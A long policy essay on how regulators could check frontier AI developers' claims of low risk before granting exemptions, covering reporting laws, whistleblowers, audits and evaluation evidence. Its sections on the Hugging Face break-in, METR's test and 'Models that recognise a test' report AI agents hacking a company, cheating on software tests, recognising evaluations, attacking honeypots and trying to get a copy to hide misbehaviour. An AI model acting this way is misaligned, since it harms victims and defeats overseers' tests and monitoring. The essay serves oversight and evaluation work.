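SB 53 also requires large developers to send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the office, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries give officials some information about unreleased models, which the EU's research exclusion may leave out of reach. But the developer chooses which facts to include, so an applicant that would omit a bad test result from its application could omit it here too.

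A developer that does so may break another part of the law. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban is not limited to statements made to Californian officials, so it might cover a misleading rebuttal sent to Brussels. But only California's attorney general can sue, and the $1m cap on penalties makes the ban a weak deterrent.

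The Commission may also never learn what California officials know. SB 53 allows them to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention foreign regulators. This provision does not cover the summaries about internal use. The simplest solution is for a regulator to require every applicant to attach copies of what it has told other governments about the model, which would make contradictions easier to spot.

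### Two incidents that came to light late

Hugging Face itself disclosed the July 2026 break-in on 16 July. It had told law enforcement and knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. DW reports that Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, said his company had suspected a frontier developer because the agent was so sophisticated.

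If OpenAI had applied for an exemption that week, the regulator could have read about the attack in the news without realising it concerned the applicant. The victim was an AI company that noticed the intrusion, investigated it and published its findings, but a small business might have done none of those things.

A reporting deadline would not have produced the information much sooner. OpenAI says it traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, one day before it told the public. The earlier delay arose because OpenAI had not noticed what its agents were doing. Deadlines that run from discovery, like California's, do not shorten that delay, and they slightly favour developers that monitor their models badly. A regulator could also ask applicants how they would detect such an attack and when they last searched their records for one.

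It is debatable whether any law required OpenAI to report the attack. No injuries were reported, so SB 53 would probably have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the attack likely falls into the EU AI Act's gap for models still in testing. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so its provider had a duty to report serious incidents. An earlier report linked by Euractiv suggests that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act.

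The details took longer to emerge. On 25 July, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Delangue called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others in the industry to study. Four days later, Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's detailed account with OpenAI's short list. More information came out at a security conference in early August, and OpenAI published a technical report later that month. OpenAI may have had good reasons to investigate first, but a regulator with a decision due in July would have had to rely mostly on Hugging Face.

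In the other case, OpenAI told the Australian government in September 2026 about access to a Medicare portal that happened in June. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI took three months to discover the problem or to report it. Better monitoring would fix slow discovery, while slow reporting would need a deadline. Either way, a government considering an exemption for OpenAI in July or August would have seen a record that left out this incident.

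### Employees and contractors

Employees can reveal things the regulator would not find through any document request, such as a manager's instruction to stop testing before the results got worse. They can also tell the regulator which documents to request. One step in the short safety case was that the developer had reported every relevant test. The regulator cannot confirm this by rerunning the tests it was given, but someone who worked on an unreported test could easily disprove it.

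SB 53 protects two kinds of report by employees, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Any employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken the law can report it to the government, and the company may not retaliate. Such violations include misleading statements about risk and failures to report incidents. Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, called "covered employees", can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

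It is unclear who belongs to this group. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could include only some members of the safety team. Even a covered employee has to judge whether the danger is large enough to count as catastrophic. Someone worried about a model that might kill 30 people could not safely assume the law protects them.

The law does not protect contractors and outside evaluators from retaliation. LawAI considers this a serious limitation because AI companies often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. It is a particular problem for exemptions, because an outside evaluator may be the only person outside the company who saw a test that the applicant left out, and an evaluator that hopes for more work already has a reason not to report it.

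The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against an employee who makes a report, which is negligible for a developer with revenue above $500m. The employee can also sue for damages. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. This is stronger protection than the fine, but the employee must be willing to take a very rich employer to court.

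Even then, California's whistleblower protections might not help a regulator outside the state. The provision for covered employees mentions the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not foreign governments. California's older whistleblower law protects reports of violations to "a government or law enforcement agency", but it is unclear whether the European Commission counts. The AI Office has launched its own whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler, but Californian engineers would want to know which law protects them before using it.

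Insiders can be wrong, and some will have grudges. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring reasonable cause. A regulator can also treat a tip as a reason to ask questions, and should not refuse an exemption because of an accusation the applicant has had no chance to answer. But giving the applicant enough detail to answer may reveal who made the accusation, especially if few people knew the facts. The safest course is often to use the tip to work out which documents to formally request, and then base the decision on those documents.

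### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

If a developer asks its employees, it knows at least as much about its own violations as they do collectively. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell explain how a regulator can get companies to report their own violations without weakening deterrence.

Suppose the fine for a violation is $450m and the regulator discovers one violation in ten. A company that breaks the rule then expects to pay $45m on average. If the regulator charges slightly less than $45m to companies that report themselves, they will all do so. Breaking the rule still costs about as much, so the deterrent is preserved. But the regulator no longer has to investigate the companies that report themselves, and those companies no longer face the risk of a $450m fine. The regulator must keep investigating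 the others, because companies would have no reason to report themselves if they couldn't be caught.

For an exemption, the discount may have to be larger, because a developer that confesses usually loses the exemption as well. Suppose that a developer discovers halfway through its exemption that its model is high-risk. If it reports this, it must buy the safeguard for the remaining time, which costs $25m, and pay any reduced fine. If it keeps quiet and the regulator finds out soon afterwards, it loses the same $25m and pays $450m. The highest reduced fine that would still lead it to report depends on the chance of discovery:

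| Chance of discovery | Average cost of silence | Highest fine at which it would report |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $95m | $70m |
| 10% | $47.5m | $22.5m |
| 5% | $23.75m | None, since reporting costs $25m even without a fine |

If the chance of discovery is 5%, even a complete amnesty won't persuade the developer to confess. The regulator could contribute at least $1.25m towards the safeguard, but it would do better to raise the chance of discovery. Protecting whistleblowers therefore makes leniency more effective, because a developer is more likely to confess if it thinks an employee might report it first.

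Leniency can also encourage delay. A developer that knew from the start that its model was high-risk could keep the exemption for 11 months and report the risk in the twelfth. To prevent this, the reduced fine should recover whatever the developer saved after it learned of the danger. A developer that reported at once would then owe nothing, while one that waited 11 months would owe almost the full saving. The regulator would need some evidence of when the developer found out, which is another use for dated test records.

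### An amnesty for old chemical studies

The EPA tried leniency on a large scale in the 1990s. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to promptly report information suggesting that a chemical poses a substantial risk. Many had old studies in their files that they had never submitted. Companies complained that the EPA's very high penalties discouraged them from auditing those files, since any study they found could increase what they owed (EPA 1991).

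The EPA insisted that its interpretation of the law had been sound, but offered companies a one-time Compliance Audit Program. A company registered, searched its files and paid $15,000 for each late study that involved effects on people and $6,000 for each other late study, up to $1m in total. The law normally allowed penalties of up to $25,000 for every day of a violation. The EPA also changed the agreement so that a company neither admitted nor denied that handing in a study was an admission of a violation, which mattered to companies that feared lawsuits (EPA, 2015).

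The programme brought in more than 10,000 studies, an alarming number for a reporting duty that had been in force for over a decade, although it probably overstates how much companies had concealed. A company reached the cap after submitting 167 studies at $6,000 each, and every further study was free, so it then had good reason to hand over anything that might conceivably count. The cap made disclosure more complete but left the EPA to work out which studies were important.

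Reporting failures continued after the amnesty. In 2004 and 2005, while the EPA was pursuing DuPont for failing to report information about PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings, the company handed over another 41 boxes of documents. According to EPA (2013), the agency already had most of the material, but DuPont should have submitted three of the new studies earlier.

An AI regulator could offer a similar amnesty before it opened an exemption procedure. Developers would have a few months to submit old test results and unreported incidents for a low, fixed penalty, and the full penalties would apply afterwards. The regulator would learn more about how often models turn out to be riskier than their developers claimed, which it needs to know to set a sensible standard of proof. But it could not easily repeat the offer, because developers that expected another amnesty would wait for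 it before reporting.

### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974, an airliner crashed into a hill while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the crew that crashed. The FAA then set up a reporting programme, but pilots hesitated to use it because the FAA could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, took over the reports, creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

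Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send NASA reports of what went wrong. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation but normally imposes no penalty, provided the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. NASA has received about two million reports.

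Reports about frontier AI would be harder to anonymise than pilots' reports, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. An expert could often guess which developer wrote a report. Developers also have less incentive to report. A pilot who reports a confusing runway may be safer on the next flight, whereas most of the harm from a dangerous model falls on people outside the company.

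A confidential reporting system is also of little help in deciding an individual exemption. If the regulator could use a report to refuse its author an exemption, the report would not be confidential in the way that matters to the author. The regulator could still use confidential reports to improve the questions it asks all applicants. Suppose three developers confidentially described how a model had recognised a safety test and behaved better than usual. The regulator could add a check for this to every application without knowing who the developers were. A confidential system could therefore supplement the compulsory reports but not replace them, because the regulator can use compulsory reports against the developers that file them.

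### Secrecy and public scrutiny

Developers will want to keep much of this information secret, sometimes for good reasons. An account of how an agent broke into a company could help someone repeat the attack, and the questions in a biology test could show someone with harmful intent what to study. Rivals could also copy training methods from a detailed application. SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

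SB 53 also exempts from California's public records law incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from covered employees. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. This report may contain little information, because the law covers few developers and defines incidents narrowly.

Too much secrecy makes exemptions hard to challenge. The biofuel producers could not check refineries' claims of hardship. Outside scientists would similarly have little evidence to examine if an AI regulator published only the developer's name and the word "granted". With more detail, they might notice that the tests were too easy or that the developer had compared its model with an unusually weak one.

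A provider facing a fine from the Commission has a right to see the evidence, which may include other companies' secrets. As a compromise, the Commission can show the full documents to a few named outside lawyers and technical experts, who must not pass them on even to the provider that hired them. A regulator could let independent scientists read exemption applications on similar terms, and publish the claims, the list of tests and the reasons for its decision. The regulator, not the applicant, should decide what to withhold, since an applicant will be tempted to treat an embarrassing result as a trade secret.

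Publicity and punishment both give developers a reason to report less. This matters most where a reporting rule leaves them discretion. Under SB 53, for example, a developer must judge whether a model's deception showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. If every such report led the regulator to refuse an exemption or waiver, developers would start classifying very few cases as material.

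A regulator can reduce this problem by treating an incident differently from a failure to report it. If an applicant promptly reported that one of its agents had escaped a test environment, the regulator could ask for more evidence about the cause and the repair before deciding. If the regulator instead learned of the escape from the victim or an employee, and the applicant had known about it, the regulator could refuse the exemption solely for not reporting it. The regulator cannot promise to ignore what a developer reports, because some reports will show that the model is too dangerous to exempt.

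## Checking whether a model is as safe as claimed

After the regulator has reviewed the application and gathered what it can from other sources, someone has to test the model. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. A single successful cyberattack shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails 20 times in a row may lack the ability or may succeed once in every 50 attempts. A model that succeeds once in every 50 attempts would fail all 20 about two-thirds of the time, and its users will make far more than 20 attempts.

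In the invented example, a flag changes the regulator's estimate much more than a pass does. Suppose a test flags 60% of high-risk models and 5% of low-risk ones. If it flags the applicant's model, the chance that the model is low-risk falls from 80% to 25%. If the model passes, the chance rises only to 90%, which is enough for an exemption because the regulator needs about 86%. But if the testers had worked less hard and would have caught only 20% of high-risk models, a pass would raise the chance to just 83%, and the regulator should refuse. Both reports would record a pass, so the regulator has to judge the testers' effort as well as the score.

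Risk also depends on a model's safeguards, not only on what it can do. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is very good at hacking, and OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every try had the same independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI adds other protections, including stricter limits on suspicious accounts and classifiers that monitor for abuse, so the real chance should be lower.

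A model's risk depends partly on who can use it. OpenAI, for example, planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first. A developer can also change the risk after the tests by training the model further, connecting it to new tools or loosening its filters, and someone who steals the model could remove its safeguards altogether. A developer that calls its model low-risk in an application therefore has to specify the version, its safeguards and who will have access to it.

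Even a developer that never lies has a lot of room to choose its evidence. Three results from 2026 show how much.

### One software test, three scores

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon". It gives the model software tasks, notes how long each would take a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated. On one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the model's score depended on how METR counted those attempts:

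| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. After METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the longest tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

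An applicant would naturally quote 11.3 hours. It could truthfully add that an independent evaluator produced the figure using its standard method, and that the result was about the same as for Claude Opus 4.6, a comparison made in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But a cheating attempt is weak evidence of whether the model could have done the task honestly. If the regulator is worried about hacking, the cheating may be the most informative part of the test, because the model found and exploited weaknesses in the software around it.

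A regulator can limit a developer's freedom to choose the scoring rule by fixing it before the tests begin and asking for results under the other rules as well. It should also fix the instructions that testers give the model. METR believes the exact wording of these instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer could try several versions and report only the best result.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI suggested that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of existing models. Since the independent measurement had failed, METR had to rely partly on the developer's information, and a regulator would have been in the same position.

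### The biology trial

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, one that could use the internet and one that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. Both groups worked on five tasks over eight weeks without human guidance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

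Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%). Chance could easily produce this difference. An applicant could accordingly cite the study as a randomised trial that found no significant effect.

That would be true, but it would be weak evidence of safety because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing. The finding of "no significant effect" mostly shows that the trial was too small to find one.

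The detailed results favour AI slightly more. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. On growing cells, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. After seeing the data, the researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a campaigner against the exemption quoted only the 2.62, that would be as selective as the applicant's use of the 5.2%.

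Suppose that beginners working without AI cause $100m of expected harm (an invented figure), that a model multiplies their chance of success by the same factor as in the trial, and that the required safeguard would prevent the increase. At the central estimate of 1.42-fold, the model adds $42m of harm. This is a little less than the safeguard's $50m cost, so the regulator should grant the exemption. If the starting figure were $120m, the added harm would be just over $50m, and the regulator should refuse. At the top of the interval, 2.62-fold, the model adds $162m of harm to the original $100m, while at the bottom, 0.74-fold, it reduces the harm. The trial is useful because it makes very large effects on beginners unlikely, but a regulator cannot rely on it to decide a close case.

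The trial also provides little evidence about experts or people skilled at getting answers from AI. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, partly because models keep improving. The models in the trial date from mid-2025, so a developer applying in late 2026 would be citing evidence about systems much older than its own.

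### A finding that changed within a month

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model meets it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had met this threshold. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the threshold.

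OpenAI attributes the change to more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public hacking benchmark, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Human experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

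A developer in a hurry could have applied for an exemption in early August and truthfully stated that no evaluation had placed its model at the Critical level, but the statement would have been false three weeks later. The regulator can guard against this by asking which evaluations are still under way and waiting for the results, even if the developer would rather release the model first.

The regulator's choice of question matters as much. "Have you found that the model is dangerous?" and "Can you rule out that it is?" would have led to different answers on 7 August. Under the first question, a developer benefits from stopping its tests early. OpenAI used the second for its own decisions, and tightened security and paused some work on Astra before it was sure whether the model was dangerous. An exemption procedure should be at least as cautious as the company's own policy.

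### Models that recognise a test

Testers normally assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. METR saw signs that this assumption is becoming less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation it was in. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

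A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than usual, and one that recognises a test of ability might do worse than it could. Either way, the score would make the model look safer to the regulator than it is.

This makes better test results hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI designed "honeypot" tests, which give a model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests. Astra never did. OpenAI regards this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, meaning that it behaves more as its developers intend. That may well be right, but a model that had become better at spotting honeypots would produce the same result. METR had raised this problem in general terms two months earlier. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring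 because OpenAI had caught it, and said that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less.

To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator needs evidence from beyond the tests. It could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and compare how the model behaves in tests with how it behaves in everyday work inside the company. The chain of thought is more informative if the developer has not penalised the model for what it writes there, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding this. A regulator should ask every applicant whether it has trained its model this way, because the test scores would not show it.

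### What happened when auditors stopped working for the polluters

Regulators that cannot do all this themselves may rely on outside auditors. In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that this arrangement can work very badly and that a different one can help a lot.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire a certified auditor each year to measure their emissions. The state could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost an estimated 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

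In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change the auditing system for about half of 473 plants over two years. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to their accuracy.

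Under the old system, auditors falsely reported in 29% of audits that a reading met the legal standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system made false reports of compliance 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly where they had been assigned at random, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

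Plants in the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions the most. Duflo and colleagues suggest that these plants expected the regulator to learn their true emissions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They found some evidence, though not from the randomised comparison, that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

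AI evaluation differs from Gujarat's pollution audits in at least two ways. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so a regulator assigning evaluators at random would have only a handful to choose from. Competent AI evaluators might also disagree for good reasons, as METR's three scores suggest, whereas competent engineers sampling the same chimney should get similar readings. Central payment does not depend on having many evaluators or on their results agreeing. A regulator could charge every applicant a fee, pay the evaluators from those fees, and have government scientists repeat a random fifth of the tests.

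### Paying auditors to stay alert

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how paying auditors for each dangerous model they catch could fail. The paper models a "regulatory market", in which the government sets safety targets and licensed private regulators check AI companies against them. Each private regulator decides whether to invest in good detection tools. The companies see its decision and then choose whether to be careful.

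Suppose that good detection tools cost $1m and that the government pays a private regulator a bounty of $1.2m for each unsafe company it catches. If the regulator buys the tools, the companies notice and behave safely, so it earns no bounty and loses $1m. If it doesn't buy them, the companies are careless, but it catches nobody and loses nothing. The bounty therefore fails to get the regulator to buy the tools, because the tools would deter the companies it is paid to catch.

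Bova and colleagues propose a "vigilant" incentive, which pays the $1.2m to every private regulator and takes it back from any that missed an unsafe company. A regulator that buys the tools now keeps $0.2m after paying for them, while one that doesn't loses the payment. In general, the payment must exceed the cost of the tools divided by 1 − d², where d is the chance that a regulator without good tools catches an unsafe company. If d is zero, the payment must exceed $1m. If d is one half, it must exceed $1.33m.

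In the simulations, many, but not all, private regulators then choose to invest. But very generous payments also encourage strict checks even on low-risk companies, which slows them down for little benefit.

The weakness of this approach is that it relies on the government to discover the dangers its private regulators missed, which in the model it always does. If it noticed only one missed danger in ten, a private regulator without tools would usually keep its payment, and the government would have to pay more than $10m to make the tools worth buying. The government might not learn that a private regulator had missed one of the most serious dangers until it caused a catastrophe.

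One solution is for the government to test auditors with problems it has planted itself. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could, under tight security, train a model to conceal a harmless but detectable ability and give it to auditors among their ordinary assignments. An auditor that approved the planted model would lose its payment, without anyone having to wait for an accident to reveal the mistake. The regulator would also get an estimate of how often its auditors miss problems, which it needs to calculate how much confidence to place in a clean result.

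### What an auditor has to see, and be free to say

METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the access an outsider could get in mid-2026. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, along with a guide to setting up the tests. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and described internal incidents. This is far more than an ordinary customer gets, and the chain of thought was especially valuable because the model cheated so often.

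METR says that a conventional evaluation before release cannot establish whether a model is learning to evade its developer's monitoring. Finding that out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. For an exemption, an auditor would need at least the records of how staff use the model, the complete list of tests and the model's training history. The auditor would also need permission to train the model further, to find out how much a determined user could get from it.

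An auditor also has to be able to report what it finds. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it understood this review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The auditor of an exemption request should send its full report directly to the regulator, which can decide what to withhold from the public.

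In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to accepting such "embedded" evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. These evaluators might see for themselves the training and internal incidents that METR could learn about only from OpenAI. But the pledges are voluntary, and their value depends largely on terms that a company could write to suit itself. If a company cites its pledge when applying for an exemption, the regulator should ask whether the evaluators have started work, which systems they can enter, who can dismiss them, and whether they may contact the regulator without permission.

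### Audit duties in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone further by requiring annual audits in SB 315. They are the first that any American law requires of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin a year after that, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

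The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains several sensible protections. Auditors must have people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the results. Auditors are entitled to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, although the developer may make them read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The auditor must describe its methods and report any material departures from the law's requirements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

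But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. The ban on payment by results does not stop a developer from hiring a more agreeable auditor the next year. The law does not provide for anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work, and even state officials are entitled only to a redacted report, so they would have some trouble catching a lenient auditor.

The audit and an exemption request also concern different questions. The audit covers whether the developer has followed the law's rules on its safety framework, including the promises in it. As in California, developers write their own promises, so one that promised little could easily get a good report. A regulator could use that report as evidence that the company's records and internal controls are reliable, which would strengthen an application, but not as evidence that a particular model is harmless.

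California has instead passed a law concerning the registration of AI auditors, AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The bill changed before it passed. The March 2026 version would have required auditors to enrol with the state, follow industry standards and avoid conflicts of interest, and a state agency would have handled reports of misconduct, according to a machine-generated summary in *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version defined a "covered audit" as one that a state law requires. Under that definition, the bill would have added little to the oversight of frontier models, because SB 53 does not require an audit. A register could still help regulators decide exemptions by giving them a list of auditors to assign and a record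 of complaints against each one.

### A checklist for a claim of low risk

A regulator could send these questions to every applicant. If an applicant cannot answer one, the regulator should ask for more evidence or refuse the exemption.

1. Which version of the model does the claim cover, with which safeguards, tools and users?
2. What is the complete list of tests, including those that earlier versions failed and those still under way?
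3. Did the testers fix the scoring rule and the instructions before they saw any results? If not, what are the results under the other reasonable choices?
4. How large an effect could the tests have missed? "No significant difference" is not an answer without an interval and the chance that the study would have detected a real danger.
5. How much time, skill and computing power did the testers use to draw out the dangerous ability, and could a determined user spend more?
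6. What signs are there that the model recognised the tests? Did the developer train it in a way that might have taught it to hide its reasoning?
7. How does the model behave in everyday use inside the company, and what incidents has the developer recorded?
8. When did the testers finish, and what has the developer changed since?
9. Who chose and paid the auditor, what could the auditor not see, and who could alter its report?
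10. Has anyone without a stake in the answer repeated a random sample of the tests?
11. What result would have persuaded the developer to drop its application? If it cannot name one, it was probably going to apply whatever the tests showed.

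## Who decides, and by what voting rule

After the tests, someone has to weigh the results and answer the applicant. A law could give that job to an official in the agency that enforces the rule, a board of outside experts, a licensed private body or a political office. These decision-makers tend to make different mistakes.

### Officials and their expert advisers

In the EU, the European Commission decides on rebuttals, so officials in its AI Office will presumably do most of the work. They can read confidential evidence and must give the applicant reasons. But if an exempt model causes a disaster, people will ask who signed the exemption, while hardly anyone will notice if a low-risk developer spends $50m on a safeguard it didn't need. This makes officials too ready to refuse. Years of dealing with the same few companies may instead make them too ready to grant exemptions, especially if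 they would like to work for one of those companies.

Outside advisers can help with both problems. The AI Act gives the Commission a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI providers and publish declarations of their interests. The panel can advise the Commission on classification and formally alert it that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. But Article 52 does not require the Commission to consult the panel before accepting a rebuttal, so experts may have no say before a model leaves the class. The Commission could fix this without new legislation by promising to ask the panel about every rebuttal and publish the answer.

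The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relied on outside advisers for decades. Its advisory committees question the company and the agency's own reviewers, usually in public, and then vote, but the FDA makes the final decision. Daval, Teng and colleagues (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2023) compared 298 committee votes on drug approvals between 2010 and 2021 with the FDA's later decisions. The agency followed 88% of the votes. It approved 97% of the drugs that committees had supported and about a third of those they had opposed, so most of its disagreements favoured the applicant. An earlier study by Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, which covered 2008 to 2015 and counted a different set of decisions, found that the FDA disagreed with its committees 22% of the time and was usually stricter when it did.

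The best-known case of the FDA departing from its advisory committee's view concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, ten of the eleven committee members voted that the drug's one successful trial could not serve as the main evidence that it worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved it the following June on different grounds, and three members resigned. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely the agency had worked with the manufacturer. The committee could not stop the approval, but because it had voted in public, outsiders could see that the agency had overruled its experts and ask why.

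### The board that California nearly created

The most detailed American design for a body that could decide exemptions is still the Board of Frontier Models in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The board would not have decided exemptions under the bill itself. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the amendments that placed the planned Frontier Model Division under a five-member board also removed the limited duty exemption. The final text of *SB 1047* gave the board nine members and required it to approve the state's regulations and guidance on frontier models before they took effect.

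The governor would have appointed five of the nine members, subject to confirmation by the state senate: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The speaker of the assembly would have chosen two academics, and a senate committee the other two members. An earlier, five-member version of the board reserved no seats for weapons, safety or cybersecurity experts, so the final board would have been better equipped to judge whether a model was dangerous.

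Members could not have a financial interest in any company the board regulated, take instructions from anyone or hold an incompatible job. These rules would have made the industry seat hard to fill, since most people who have recently worked at a frontier developer own shares in it. The most likely candidates would have been people from smaller companies that the board did not regulate. The membership rules set no waiting period before a former member could join a developer.

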